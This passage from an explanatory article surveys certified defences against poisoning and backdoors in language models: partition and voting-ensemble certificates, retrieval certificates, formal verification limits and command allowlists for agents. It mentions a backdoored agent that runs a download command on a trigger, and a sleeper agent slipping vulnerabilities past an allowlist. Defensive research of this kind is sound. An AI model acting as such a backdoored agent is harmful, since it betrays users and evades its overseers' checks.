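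The method guarantees that the presence of a sufficiently short trigger cannot change the prediction, even if the defender does not know the trigger's words. However, a trigger based on a topic or writing style can involve so many words that it reaches most of the groups. Splitting up the words also removes much of the context that a model needs to write a coherent answer, so the method does not carry over easily from classification to generation.

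*Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) compared several practical defences for text classifiers and found that a variant of Deep Partition Aggregation worked best. It describes the computation needed to train the method's many models as a serious limitation, even for classifiers.

### Certificates for generated text

In a voting ensemble of language models, each model proposes the next token and the ensemble outputs the most popular one. The first token is like a label, so the usual certificate applies. Later tokens are harder to certify because each depends on the ones before it. If poison changes the third token, the certificate for the fourth no longer applies, because it was computed for the original third token.

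Ghitu and Wicker certify two properties of generated text. Stability means no attack within the budget changes any certified token. Validity means no attack within the budget makes the ensemble produce an output from a specified harmful set.

A certificate that rules out a particular harmful word can withstand many more changed votes than one that guarantees the chosen word stays the same. Suppose 100 models vote on the first word of an answer, with 45 votes for "You", 40 for "To", 15 for "First" and none for "Bleach". "You" leads by five votes, so it is certified to remain the first word after at most two changes. To make "Bleach" win, the attacker has to take votes from both "You" and "To" until "Bleach" has more than either. This takes 29 changes, so the answer is certified not to begin with "Bleach" after up to 28. The ensemble produces a harmful sentence only if it chooses every token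 in it, so one token that the attacker cannot force rules the sentence out.

Ghitu and Wicker report three main results for models trained in this way:

- For agents that call software tools, they certified validity when the attacker could modify up to 0.5% of the dataset.
- Against nine changed training examples, they certified validity in more than 90% of cases, over stretches of more than 20 tokens.
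- For models trained on human preferences, they certified stability over eight tokens.

A budget of 0.5% is possible only because these datasets are for post-training. There must be at least twice as many models as changes, which means at least one model for every 100 examples, so each model can train on at most about 100 examples on average. A pre-trained model can learn a narrow task from 100 examples, but nobody can pre-train a useful language model on 100 documents.

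The certificates were weaker for direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, than for fine-tuning on example answers. Voting across the ensemble reduced the success rate of practical backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. Running the whole ensemble is slow. Fine-tuning only part of each model reduces the delay but weakens the guarantee.

Validity also depends on the harmful set. The download command in Hu and colleagues' experiment is relatively easy to list because it is a fixed string, but a defender would not know the attacker's web address in advance, and the agent can write the command with different options. Subtle vulnerabilities in code would be much harder to list.

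### Certifying one stage of training

A certificate for post-training takes the pre-trained model as given. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, all the poison was in the pre-training data, and the post-training data were clean. A certificate that limited the effect of poisoned post-training data could therefore be valid for the agent with the 92.7% success rate.

Voting would not necessarily help either, because every copy that a developer fine-tunes from the same backdoored model may inherit the backdoor.

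Certificates for retrieval have a similar limit. A system with retrieval looks up documents and gives them to the model along with the user's question. Chong Xiang and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind *CBD*, certify the system's answers against an attacker who corrupts some of the retrieved documents, but their certificates don't cover the model itself. One version gets a separate answer from each document and keeps the keywords that appear often. Another combines the model's next-token probabilities for the separate documents and accepts a token only if its lead is large enough.

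No published certificate appears to bound the effect of poisoned data on a language model's full pre-training run. Replaying the run does not provide such a bound, because a faithful replay reproduces any backdoor that came from the data.

### Verifying a finished language model

Childress and colleagues state in their 2025 survey that formal verifiers for backdoors time out or give overly loose bounds beyond roughly 10 million parameters. Newer results contradict this as a general size limit. In the 2026 verification competition, α,β-CROWN completed every task on VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but did not resolve many tasks on far smaller image transformers.

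However, the VGG-16 proofs are only local. For the stronger claim that no trigger of a given kind works, 10 million parameters would be a generous limit on network size. Pham and Sun ran their full statistical test on digit-recognition networks with at most about 50,000 parameters.

The survey's pessimistic conclusion about language models still seems justified. The 4-billion-parameter agent is more than 50,000 times larger than the image transformers in the competition, and language models are usually transformers too. As a direction for research, Childress and colleagues suggest dividing a large network into blocks, verifying each one and combining the proofs. The combined proof would have to cover how the blocks interact, because a trigger may activate a backdoor only through several of them together.

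A developer can also put a smaller, verifiable component around the model. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, for example against a list of permitted commands. A program that does this can be simple enough to verify completely, and its guarantee holds whatever the model learned in training. But the guarantee covers only what the list controls. A sleeper agent that is allowed to edit code could still insert a vulnerability using only permitted commands.
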